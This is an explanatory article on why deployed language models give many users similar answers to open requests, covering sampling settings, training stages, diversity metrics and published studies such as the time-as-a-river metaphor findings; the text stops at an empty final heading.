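# Output homogenisation in deployed language models: its causes and how to measure it across users

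## How an assistant's answers are produced and what homogenisation means

Output homogenisation is the narrowing of a language model's answers to open requests, so that many people who ask the same thing receive much the same reply. Suppose a thousand users each ask an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude to "Write a metaphor about time". Writers have compared time to a thief, a healer, a wheel and an arrow, and any of these would satisfy the request. If most of the users are told that time is a river, each has a usable metaphor, and nobody can detect the repetition without comparing replies from different users.

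Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected fifty replies from each of 25 models asked for a metaphor for time, and reported a large group of rivers and a smaller group of weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated this with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had a language model label what each of the 750 replies compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of replies, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies offered several metaphors. They argue that there is one dominant comparison with many rare ones, rather than two groups. They also tried eleven other topics and found that time was among the least varied, so the river is closer to an extreme case than a typical one.

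A thousand people writing without help would also repeat one another, but neither study collected their metaphors, so neither can show whether 80% is too much. Homogenisation means that answers to requests with many good replies are more alike than those in a stated comparison group, such as human answers or the same model's answers at an earlier stage of its training.

### From probabilities to one reply

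A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, as Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers turn raw language models into assistants. For example, if a model assigns "river" a probability of 0.6 after "Time is a", and a full stop a probability of 0.5 after "Time is a river", it completes the sentence that way with probability 0.3. The answer distribution is the set of probabilities the model assigns to all possible answers to one prompt.

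Users see only text sampled from the model's distribution. Software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond One Output* that people therefore judge a model by single samples and over-generalise from them. Their example is the name "Elara Voss", which models give to invented characters remarkably often, although it did not appear in public records or published text before 2023. The name seems plausible to someone who sees it once, and only repeated sampling shows how often it recurs. One researcher they interviewed had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand in ChatGPT hundreds of times.

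Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. The software raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the three candidate tokens are "river" at 0.6, "thief" at 0.3 and "weaver" at 0.1. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the probability of "river" rises to 0.78 and that of "weaver" falls to 0.02, while at 2, "river" falls to 0.47 and "weaver" rises to 0.19. Near zero, every draw produces "river", so a thousand users would get the same word even though the other two were also good choices.

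A second common setting, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p and discards the rest. Setting p to 0.9 removes the weaver from the example. Jiang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0 with top-p at 0.9, and Schaeffer and colleagues used the same settings except for one provider's models. A low temperature therefore cannot explain why river comparisons were so common, although top-p will have removed some rare comparisons. Raising the temperature further makes bad tokens more likely along with good ones, so the text tends to become incoherent.

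### What the model learns from at each stage

Training sets the probabilities in stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model, lists these stages in a now familiar order: pre-training with two follow-up stages, then supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert notes that a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", since lists of questions are a common kind of text.

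Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model on example requests paired with written answers. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but only its predictions of the answer's tokens count, so it learns to produce replies rather than requests. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose approach others followed, used about 10,000 examples, mostly from human writers. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them from other models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

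In preference training, the assistant learns from judgements instead of example answers. People (or, increasingly, other models) compare two answers to the same prompt and say which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use these comparisons to train a reward model, which is a language model altered to return a single score for a prompt and an answer. They usually assume that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), where r_A and r_B are the answers' scores. If the river answer scores 2 and the thief answer scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a judge prefers the river. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result. The assistant then writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the learning algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring answers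 more probable. Each score rates a single answer without accounting for what other users received. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but trains the assistant directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether the answer is right. If the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, the model gets a reward of 1 for answering 77 and 0 for any other answer. To check code, the program runs tests. No program can check whether a metaphor about time is right, so RLVR affects answers to such requests only indirectly, by changing parameters the model uses for every request.

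Developers no longer run the training stages in one fixed order. DeepSeek R1 began with SFT on more than 100,000 reasoning samples, went through large-scale RLVR, returned to SFT on about 800,000 samples and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. Several 2026 recipes involve training specialist models and distilling them into one. Finding the stage at which a model's answers narrowed therefore requires checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at each stage of training. Olmo 3 is valuable for this purpose because its developers published its checkpoints.

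### The KL penalty

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a model that chases its scores too hard ends up exploiting its mistakes. Developers therefore subtract from the reward a cost for moving away from the reference model, the model from which reinforcement learning starts. Most often that is the SFT model. The cost is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions P and Q:

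KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

Here P is the answer distribution of the model in training, Q is the reference model's, and the sum is over all answers y.

Suppose that only two answers exist, the river and the thief, and that the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. Training moves the river to 0.9 and the thief to 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The penalty is this divergence multiplied by a weight, β. If the reward model scores the river 1.0 and the thief 0.8, the change raises the average reward from 0.90 to 0.98, a gain of 0.08. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.037, less than the gain, so the change improves the overall score. With β at 1, the penalty is 0.37, and keeping the original probabilities would score higher.

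The measure is not symmetrical, and swapping P and Q in the example gives 0.51. The gap is much larger when a model drops an answer. If it never gives the thief, the divergence is ln 2, about 0.69, but with P and Q swapped it is infinite. Lambert calls the direction used in reinforcement learning "mode-seeking", because a model can concentrate its probability on one or a few likely answers and neglect other good ones with only a limited penalty. SFT minimises the opposite direction, which he calls "mode-covering", because it heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to answers that occur in the training data. DPO's formula includes the KL penalty, with the same β. Several RLVR runs for reasoning models, including Magistral and Skywork OR-1, left the penalty out.

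### Three kinds of sameness

One model may repeat itself when given the same prompt repeatedly. Different users of one model may receive similar answers. Models from different developers may also produce similar answers. For example, when Jiang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o to describe a collection of iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Researchers mostly measure repetition within one model and similarity between models, but the public mostly worries about different users receiving similar answers.

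For the thousand users above, repetition within the model and sameness across users are equivalent if everyone types the same words into a new conversation with the same model and settings. Every reply is then an independent draw from the same distribution of answers. If the river has probability 0.8, two replies will both use it with probability 0.64, whether one person asked twice or two people asked once each. A researcher can therefore measure sameness across these users by using a script to send the prompt repeatedly.

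The equivalence fails when the contexts differ, because the model's output depends on the whole context. The context includes earlier messages and the system prompt, a block of instructions that the provider or an app's developer places before the conversation and that may contain the date and time. A user whose earlier messages were all about knitting might get a weaver nine times in ten and a river otherwise, while her neighbour gets them in the opposite proportions. Each would find the assistant repetitive, but rivers and weavers are equally common across the two users. Within-user diversity, the variety in what one user's prompt could return, is low here. Between-user diversity, the variety due to differences between users, is high, and so is pooled diversity, the variety over all users together. Conversely, if every user's prompt is equally likely to return any of fifty metaphors, within-user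 diversity is high and between-user diversity is zero, but two users will still rarely get the same metaphor.

Even a single user seldom repeats a prompt exactly. If someone types "another one" in the same conversation, the first metaphor is still in the model's context, and the model may well avoid it. Wording also varies. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the request behind the original time plot was "Write a metaphor involving time", although the paper's text gave it as "about time". Such differences need not change the answers, but they mean that repeatedly sampling one bare prompt measures what users receive only under conditions that probably few users meet.

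Different developers' models can each repeat themselves without agreeing with one another. For example, one model could always answer with a river and its competitor always with a thief. The 80.5% figure pools fifteen models, so it mixes repetition within a model with agreement between models. The rare comparisons in that pool came largely from five models that tended to offer several metaphors in one answer. Among the 617 replies that gave only one metaphor, the river's share rose to 85.1%.

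### When sameness is a fault

What should vary between answers depends on the task. A thousand users who ask for the sum of 17 and 25 should all get 42. Two students who ask for a proof of Pythagoras's theorem may benefit from different approaches, but both proofs must prove the theorem. Two people who ask for a bedtime story don't need the same plot. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks into eight categories and describes what should vary in each.

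| Kind of task | Example from Jain and colleagues | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | Which correct answer |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary six-sided die | The outcome |
| Problem with a checkable solution | How many divisors has 196? | The method only |
| Open problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach |
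| Encyclopaedic question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Plot, tone, theme and the like |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | The viewpoint |

Treating all of these alike does harm. When Jain and colleagues raised the temperature or told models in general terms to be diverse, questions with one correct answer received on average about two different answers in five attempts, at most one of which could be right. The practitioners Reif and colleagues interviewed wanted consistency for facts and variety for creative writing. Several also used models to generate artificial datasets, where uniform output was a serious problem.

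The classification has some support from human judgement. Eleven annotators marked pairs of GPT-4o replies as the same or different using its definitions, and another eleven did so without them. The majority verdicts of the two groups correlated at 0.90. The study was small, at 105 pairs, and left out problems with checkable solutions because the annotators lacked the necessary mathematics. Agreement among annotators was lowest for creative writing, at 74%, the category to which complaints about sameness most naturally apply. One of the practitioners in the interviews illustrated the difficulty by asking whether stories are similar if their many plots all concern a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido.

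Contested advice also raises the question of whether answers should vary between users or each contain several views. An assistant could give different users different opinions on whether to rent or buy a house, or it could give all of them one answer that sets out both sides. The second policy makes the replies nearly identical across users but still exposes each user to several views. Counting similar replies would class this policy as homogenised, though many users would prefer it. Stories and metaphors are a simpler case, since a reader usually wants one good one and the loss from repetition is to readers as a group.

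### Candidate causes

There are five possible explanations for why answers to open requests might become less varied. The training objective may concentrate probability on a few high-scoring answers, even if the scores are fair. The people who compare answers may prefer familiar ones, so the reward model learns to score a common answer above an equally good rare one. The written answers in the fine-tuning data may already resemble one another, particularly where other models wrote them. A few stock answers may already be especially common in the pre-training text, and this pattern then carries over into the later stages. Or the model may be able to give a wide range of answers, but short prompts, shared system prompts and product settings fail to elicit them.

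## Measuring how alike answers are across users

Testing any of these explanations requires a measure of how alike users' answers are, and the result depends on what counts as the same answer. "Time is a river" and "The hours flow past us like water" share no words but make nearly the same comparison. The practitioners whom Reif and colleagues interviewed often talked about how much a model's outputs varied, but they had no shared definition of this variation because text has no agreed unit for measuring it.

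### What counts as the same answer

Wording is the easiest thing to compare across answers, and comparing it reveals shared templates. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) examines introductions that models wrote for many different personas. It replaces the names and numbers in each opening sentence with placeholders, then counts how many openings match. Nearly three quarters of CoSER-Llama-8B's openings were unique as written, but 20.5% shared a single template after the replacement.

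Answers can also be worded differently but mean the same thing. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) gives the example of someone who asks what he missed in the first twenty minutes. The replies "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful" differ in form but have the same content. "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?" differ in both form and content.

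A single verdict of "same" or "different" is too coarse for a long factual reply. Two essays on the Berlin Wall, for example, might share thirty claims and differ in ten. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) therefore had a language model split each reply into separate claims about the world, and grouped claims that imply one another. For advice, it may be better to compare what the replies recommend, since two replies can make the same points about renting and buying but recommend opposite choices.

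For metaphors, the unit is the core idea, which Schaeffer and colleagues took to be whatever a reply compared time to. This unit can still be made coarser or finer. Merging "ocean" and "tide" into "river" would make the answers look more alike, while splitting the river answers by what they assert about time, of which the labelling found 49 kinds, would make them look more varied. Because the texts alone don't determine the right granularity, an analyst should fix the unit before seeing the answers, based on what a user making that request would notice, and check whether the conclusion holds with a coarser or finer unit. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the river was by far the most common comparison at every granularity they examined.

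### Scores that compare texts

The oldest scores count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of replies divided by the total number. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" contain six two-word runs, four of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.67. Longer texts repeat common runs more often, so the score falls with length. A corrected version, EAD, divides the number of different n-grams by the number expected from random draws. Self-BLEU applies BLEU, a measure of n-gram overlap from machine translation, to pairs of replies from the same model. A high average means the replies are alike.

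Measures that only count words can mistake paraphrase for variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the Olmo 3 model through its training stages. On story prompts, EAD, which is based on word counts, rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final reasoning model, while a measure of difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

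Meaning-based scores usually start from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts are unrelated. Jiang and colleagues averaged it over all 1,225 pairs in a pool of fifty replies to the same prompt. But similar topic, length and tone also raise the cosine, and researchers disagree about whether 0.8 shows convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues compared cosines with labels for each reply's core idea, and found that a pair that shared an idea had a higher cosine than a pair that did not about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

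An average also doesn't show how the answers in the pool are distributed. A mean cosine similarity of 0.8 could come from fifty mild rewordings of one idea, or from one dominant idea with a few quite different ones.

Natural language inference (NLI) models classify whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Karouzos and colleagues used these classifications to compute a diversity score, which exceeds 1 when contradictions outweigh implications. The score captures differences in stance better than cosine similarity does, since "buy" and "don't buy" have similar embeddings. It works poorly for fiction, because two stories with different heroes can contradict each other without differing in any way a reader cares about. A high score on a contested question may also reflect incoherence. One Olmo 3 model's answers to value-laden prompts still contradicted each other after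 their phrasing had converged, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model was expressing several stances or no consistent stance.

The Vendi score converts pairwise similarities into an effective number of dissimilar answers. The calculation divides the n-by-n table of similarities by n and finds its eigenvalues λ, which are non-negative, sum to one, and measure how much of the pool lies along each independent direction. The score is

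Vendi = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

The Vendi score of n answers equals 1 if they are all identical and n if they have nothing in common. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues used to compute the score are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If a river metaphor and a thief metaphor have a cosine similarity of 0.7, they count as about 1.5 answers, although a reader would count two. Flaws in the embeddings therefore carry over into the Vendi score.

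Rao's quadratic entropy is the expected dissimilarity of two answers drawn at random:

Q = Σ Σ p_i p_j d_ij

In Q, p_i is the share of answer i and d_ij is the dissimilarity between answers i and j. If dissimilarity is one minus the cosine, Q is one minus the average cosine over all pairs, including each reply paired with itself. Schaeffer and colleagues removed these self-pairs to convert a Q of 0.191 into a mean cosine of 0.805.

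These scores can rank the same replies very differently. Of the twelve metaphor topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested, time had the least varied replies within models by Rao's Q but the second most varied by effective rank, a close relative of the Vendi score that first subtracts the average reply. Q was small because the replies clustered closely around the metaphor of time as a river. Effective rank was high because their small deviations pointed in many directions. Q is more relevant to whether users get the same metaphor.

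### Scores that count answers

Once each reply has a label, such as "river" or "thief", an analyst can work with the shares of the labels and leave similarity aside. The entropy of the shares is

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

and the effective number of answers is exp(H), the number of equally common answers that would have the same entropy. If K answers are equally common, it equals K. Wright and colleagues prefer it to entropy because it scales sensibly: a model with twice as many equally common claims gets twice the score. They also prefer it to a plain count of different claims, which gives a claim that appears once the same weight as one that appears in every reply.

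Another useful number is the chance that two random users get the same answer, which is the sum of squared shares:

M = Σ p_i²

This is Rao's Q turned round. If different answers have dissimilarity 1 and identical ones 0, then Q = 1 − M.

It helps to report both the effective number and M. Among the 617 replies in which a model offered a single metaphor for time, 85.1% used the river, which puts M at about 0.73. The effective number of metaphors was 1.86, which on its own could suggest two roughly equal groups, for which M would be about 0.5. The two measures differ because entropy gives more weight to the rare metaphors, while M depends almost entirely on the common one. If the concern is that users receive the same answer, M measures it more directly.

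Studies need a rule for counting replies that give several answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted every comparison in all 750 replies, including those that listed several metaphors, the effective number rose to 6.23, even though four in five replies still contained a river. The larger figure describes the comparisons users would see rather than how many kinds of reply they would get.

### Splitting variety within and between users

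Pooled diversity mixes within-user and between-user diversity, and entropy separates the two exactly.

Let U be everything the model receives from a user's side, including the wording, the earlier messages and the system prompt, and let Y be the answer. A share w(u) of users have context u, and P(y|u) is the probability that the model gives them answer y. The pooled probability of y is P(y) = Σ w(u) P(y|u), so the pooled entropy is

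H(Y) = −Σ_u w(u) Σ_y P(y|u) ln P(y)

Since ln P(y) = ln P(y|u) − ln( P(y|u) / P(y) ), this becomes

H(Y) = Σ_u w(u) H(Y|u) + Σ_u w(u) KL( P(Y|u) ‖ P(Y) )

The sum of entropies, written H(Y|U), is the average uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who knows the user's context. The sum of KL divergences is the mutual information I(U;Y), the average amount that knowing the context tells one about the answer. Exponentiating both sides turns the sum into a product:

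exp H(Y) = exp H(Y|U) × exp I(U;Y)

The pooled effective number equals the within-user number times the between-user number. The between-user number is 1 if every user's answers come from the same distribution, and it cannot exceed the number of different answers. The within-user number is the geometric mean of the users' individual effective numbers. If half the users always get one answer and the other half get one of four equally likely answers, it is 2, whereas the arithmetic mean would be 2.5.

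In the earlier example, the knitter and her neighbour have opposite 90:10 splits between weavers and rivers, so each user's answers have an effective number of 1.38. The pooled answers have an effective number of 2, so the between-user number is 2/1.38, or 1.45.

For Rao's Q, this split is additive, so pooled Q equals the average Q within groups plus a between-group part. Schaeffer and colleagues applied it with models rather than users as the groups. For metaphors about time, the average within a model was 0.144 and the pooled value was 0.301, so differences between the fifteen models' average replies accounted for slightly more than half of the variety. This is surprising because most replies involved a river. However, embeddings also reflect length and style, and some models answered with long lists, so much of the difference may have little to do with the metaphors.

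### Three populations with three possible answers

Suppose a request has only three possible answers, and consider three populations of users.

| Population | What each user faces | Within-user | Between-user | Pooled | Chance that two users match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The same shares for all: 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.66 |
| B | Always one answer, with users split evenly among the three | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1/3 |
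| C | Equal thirds for all | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |

Sending one user's prompt a thousand times gives the right result for A and C, where every user's answers come from the same distribution. In B, the researcher gets the same answer a thousand times and reports an effective number of 1 and a match chance of 1, although two users in B match only a third of the time.

Collecting one reply from each of a thousand users correctly identifies A but cannot distinguish B from C, because both produce even thirds. A user who asks again will get the same answer under B but probably a different one under C, so telling them apart takes several replies from each of several users.

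A user in population C who dislikes an answer can regenerate it, but a user in B would do better to have someone else type the request. Neither approach helps much in A, where four fifths of all replies are the same whoever asks. Population A best fits the public worry about homogenisation, yet a study that samples one prompt repeatedly could report even more homogeneity in B.

### Building a sample of users

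Researchers outside the AI companies have mostly used prompts as a substitute for real users. Wright and colleagues started from 1,000 human-written templates of the form "write me an essay about" a topic, kept the 479 that sought information, and drew 200 of them to use with each of 155 topics. This captures differences in wording and format, but none of the simulated users has a history with the assistant. Jiang and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, but they repeatedly sampled responses to each prompt and did not compare how different people had made the same request.

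A direct measurement would start with real conversations and group the requests by intent, so that "metaphor for time please" and "I need an image for time passing" go in the same group. If that group also included requests for metaphors about grief, users would get different answers because they asked for different things, which would make between-user diversity look too high. If it included only identical wordings, it would leave out differences in phrasing, which are one of the main ways users differ. The people who group the requests should not see the answers beforehand, because they might sort by those instead.

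The analyst then draws users at random from each group and takes one answer from each user, so that people who regenerate replies many times don't get extra weight. These answers form the pooled distribution. To obtain the within-user part, the analyst replays each sampled context several times with the same model and settings. The analyst must do this soon, because providers withdraw models. When Schaeffer and colleagues returned to check a detail of wording, two of their fifteen models were already gone.

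An average over groups depends on how much each request counts. Suppose that one common request makes up 90% of traffic and has a match chance of 0.6, while nine rare requests share the other 10% and each have a match chance of 0.1. The average is 0.55 if requests are weighted by traffic, but 0.15 if each distinct request counts once. Benchmarks that give every prompt equal weight report the second kind of average, which describes the typical request, even when their conclusions are about what users receive in a typical exchange.

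#### Bias in small samples

Small samples make entropy look too low because they miss rare answers. Ten replies can never show an effective number above ten, even if the model can produce many more answers. Small samples distort the split between within-user and between-user diversity even more, and can show substantial differences between users where none exist. Suppose an analyst studies population C with many users but only two replies from each. A user's two replies match a third of the time, giving an entropy of 0, and otherwise differ, giving an entropy of ln 2. The average is 0.46, so the within-user number appears to be 1.6 rather than 3, and the between-user number appears to be 1.9 rather than 1.

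The match chance avoids this problem. If n_i of n users received answer i, the share of pairs that match,

Σ n_i (n_i − 1) / ( n (n − 1) )

is on average equal to M for any sample of two or more. It leaves out each user's match with herself, which squaring the observed shares would wrongly include.

Equal sample sizes don't make comparisons of effective numbers fair either. A hundred replies may reveal nearly everything a repetitive model has to offer and only a fraction of what a varied one could produce, so the gap between them looks too small. Wright and colleagues corrected for this with a method from ecology, where researchers face the same problem in counting species. They estimated each sample's coverage, the share of the full distribution that belongs to claims already seen:

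coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / ( (n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂ )

Here f₁ is the number of claims that occur once and f₂ the number that occur twice. For a sample of 100 claims with f₁ = 20 and f₂ = 10, coverage is about 80%. They then reduced the samples to the lowest coverage that any model reached on that topic and compared the effective numbers at that level.

#### Confidence intervals

Fifty answers to one prompt tell us less about a model's behaviour than single answers to fifty prompts, because they all reflect the peculiarities of that prompt. For a simple average, such as the share of replies that use a stock phrase, collecting m answers per prompt multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, where r is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. With fifty answers to each of fifty prompts and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 10.8, so the 2,500 answers give about as much precision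 as 230 independent ones. Treating the 1,225 pairs of answers to each prompt as independent would overstate the precision even more than treating the individual answers as independent.

The usual way to estimate the score's uncertainty is to resample whole prompts with all their answers, recompute the score each time, and take the range that contains 95% of the results. Wright and colleagues similarly computed their intervals from topic-level scores. With only a dozen topics, estimates for other topics remain very uncertain even if the number of replies is very large.

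#### Privacy

A cross-user sample is more realistic when it includes users' earlier messages, but these can contain sensitive information such as medical details, names and employers' documents. Providers hold these records, while outsiders mostly have public collections of conversations, whose contributors may differ from other users. Deleting the personal details protects people but changes the input, which can alter the between-user diversity being measured.

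As a compromise, a provider could replay the conversations internally and publish only a count for each answer, withholding rare answers that might identify someone. This would affect some scores more than others. In the pool of 617 single metaphors, dropping every comparison with fewer than seven replies lowers the effective number from 1.86 to 1.69 but raises the match chance only from 0.73 to 0.76. A provider that publishes one number under such rules should probably choose the match chance.

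### Measuring topics one at a time

A single score does not show which answers users have stopped seeing. Suppose 80% of a model's replies about climate policy recommend solar power, 10% recommend nuclear power and 10% recommend insulation. If the next version recommends nuclear power in 80% of replies and the other two in 10% each, most users will read a different recommendation than before, but the effective number will still be 1.9 and the match chance 0.66.

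Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, measured such shifts by tracking how often each climate solution appeared. They wrote 64 paraphrases of a request for the best or most promising solution and sent each one fifty times to each of 29 models. A language model extracted keywords from the replies. The researchers used clustering and manual sorting to group 12,000 of the keywords into topics, and a program assigned the remaining 83,568 to the nearest group, which resulted in 48 topics. In manual checks, the keyword extraction found 94% of the keywords a person had marked, and 89% of topic assignments were correct.

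For each topic, they then modelled the number of replies out of fifty that mentioned it. With p as the probability of a mention,

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = baseline + effect of model type + effect of model family + effect of prompt wording

The model types are a base model, a post-trained model of similar size, and a larger post-trained model. An effect of −1 on the log-odds scale would reduce the share of replies that mention a topic from 50% to 27%. The method has a separate term for the prompt's wording, so a topic that only one paraphrase tends to elicit isn't mistaken for one that is common across all wordings. It also uses a separate equation for each topic, so it can handle replies that mention several. The paraphrases stand in for users, so the method measures differences in wording but not in personal context.

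A list of topics can also be used to check what is missing. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) defines diversity as coverage of the valid answers to a question, and distinguishes this from the representation of different groups of people. A system could represent every group equally and still draw on a narrow part of what each group knows. To measure coverage, someone must decide which answers are valid, which is manageable when the question asks for Spanish-speaking countries and much harder when it asks for metaphors.

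### How well automatic scores match human judgement

Tevet and Berant tested the scores on answers whose variety they controlled. Crowd workers wrote five replies to a prompt, making the content as different as possible, then picked one reply and rephrased it five times. A good score should separate the varied sets from the rephrased ones. Across three writing tasks, other people's ratings correlated with the true type of set at 0.63 to 0.85. The best embedding score correlated at 0.59 to 0.77, and distinct-n at only 0.33 to 0.57. The embedding-based scores did substantially worse on a harder collection, selected so that wording did not indicate the type of set.

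They also checked which scores responded to temperature. Distinct-n correlated with temperature more strongly (0.76 to 0.91) than the human ratings did (0.69 to 0.81), probably because raising the temperature mostly changed the wording and left the content much the same. The text generators and embeddings dated from around 2019, and newer ones may behave differently.

More recently, Jain and colleagues had people mark 105 pairs of GPT-4o replies as same or different. Embedding distance correlated with the majority verdict at 0.78, and vocabulary overlap at 0.63. Language models acting as judges, with instructions on what should vary in each kind of task, reached 0.90 to 0.94. Much of that lead came from easy categories such as dice rolls, where the judges agreed perfectly with people. On creative writing, the judges' correlations ranged from 0.67 to 0.87, compared with 0.79 for embedding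 distance, and each category had only fifteen pairs. It therefore isn't clear that model judges are more accurate than embedding distance for stories and metaphors.

Schaeffer and colleagues object that asking a language model to rate the similarity of model-written texts is circular, since such judges favour text like their own and their ratings change with the phrasing of the question. Asking a model to name what a reply compares time to is safer, because a reader can check the label. A second instance of the labelling model read 100 of their replies without seeing the existing labels, and the main comparison it named was always among those already recorded, allowing for synonyms. This shows that the labels are repeatable, but it is weaker evidence that people would assign the same ones, since both readers were language models.

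Human judgements of diversity also have limits. In Tevet and Berant's pilot, raters marked varied but badly written sets as less diverse and had trouble judging sets of more than ten replies. In one of Reif and colleagues' experiments, people compared the diversity of two sets more accurately from a graph of merged replies than from a list.

Researchers can correct the automatic result by having people label a few hundred pairs from the sample under study. Suppose a judge marks 90% of true matches as the same, but also marks 10% of pairs of different answers as the same. If the true match chance is M, the measured value will be 0.9M + 0.1(1 − M). Population A, at 0.66, would appear as 0.63, and B and C, at one third, as 0.37. An uncorrected study will therefore understate the difference between a homogenised population and a varied one. Subtracting 0.1 from the measured value and dividing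 by 0.8 recovers M, provided the error rates come from the same kind of request, so rates measured on trivia questions would not be suitable for requests for metaphors.

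## Do deployed models give users the same answers?

The best-known evidence that deployed models give users the same answers comes from real user requests. Jiang and colleagues took 37,426 short English messages that WildChat users had sent to GPT-4 and used GPT-4o to select those with several good answers. This left 26,070 requests, ranging from a short poem about watching a sunset to the best way to invest 60,000 euros. The team tested more than 70 models but measured similarity on only 100 of the requests, collecting fifty replies to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, a model's fifty replies to a request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Random pairs drawn from all the replies scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

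Some of these requests may be less open than they look. Three people judged each of 100 requests, and a majority considered 89 of them open-ended. When asked how many reasonable answers a request had, they chose "more than 20" in 35% of judgements and "fewer than 3" in 19%. But the openness of a request made little difference to how similar the models' answers were. Average similarity was 0.80 for requests that at least one judge thought had more than 20 answers, and 0.84 for the rest.

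The researchers also sampled replies at a temperature of 2 using min-p, which discards more or fewer unlikely tokens depending on how confident the model is. They found that 61.2% of pairs of replies still had a similarity above 0.8.

Models from different developers also gave similar replies. The average similarity between two models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.81 with GPT-4o and 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models. For each request, the researchers also pooled 1,250 replies from 25 models and selected the fifty most similar. On average, these came from about eight models, whereas all fifty would have come from a single model if every model had its own ideas and style. A user who dislikes one assistant's answer may therefore get a similar answer from a competitor.

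### Fewer claims than a web search

Wright and colleagues looked at factual writing instead. They asked 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 about 155 topics, wording the request 200 ways for each topic. The 1.7 million replies contained about 70 million claims. For comparison, they extracted the claims from the top forty pages Google returned for each topic. The search results had an average effective number of 3,110 claims per topic, more than any model. GPT-5 came closest with 2,621, or 16% fewer. (The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), puts the shortfall at 18.7%, but in the paper that is how much more varied the search results were than GPT-5.) Most models were much further behind. The researchers estimated that an average model had an effective number of about 940 claims when it answered from memory and about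 1,600 when it could use retrieved web pages.

Newer versions were more varied than older ones in every model family except Qwen, with the largest jumps at Gemma 3 and GPT-5. Small models were more varied than large ones. For topics tied to a particular country, the researchers also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia. For five of eight countries, the models covered a significantly wider range of claims from the English-language pages than from the local-language ones, and no country showed a significant difference in the other direction. The prompts were in English, which may explain part of this gap.

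The search comparison covers all the claims that many people could come across, but few people read forty pages, and someone who reads only the first result may learn less than from one long reply. Web pages also have many writers, whose varied wording makes it harder to recognise equivalent claims. In the researchers' checks, about 14% of the claims left out of a group belonged in it. If this error is more common for web pages than for model text, the search results will look more varied than they are. The adjustment for sample size, however, understates how varied the search results were, because the researchers cut the models' samples to equal coverage, but the search results often had lower coverage to begin with.

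A high effective number of claims also doesn't mean that users get different replies. Suppose a topic has fifty equally common claims, so the effective number is 50. If every reply contains all fifty, all users learn the same things. If every reply contains just one, two users rarely get the same claim. Newer models may score higher on this measure partly because they go into more detail, which would not make replies differ more between users.

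### One-word answers

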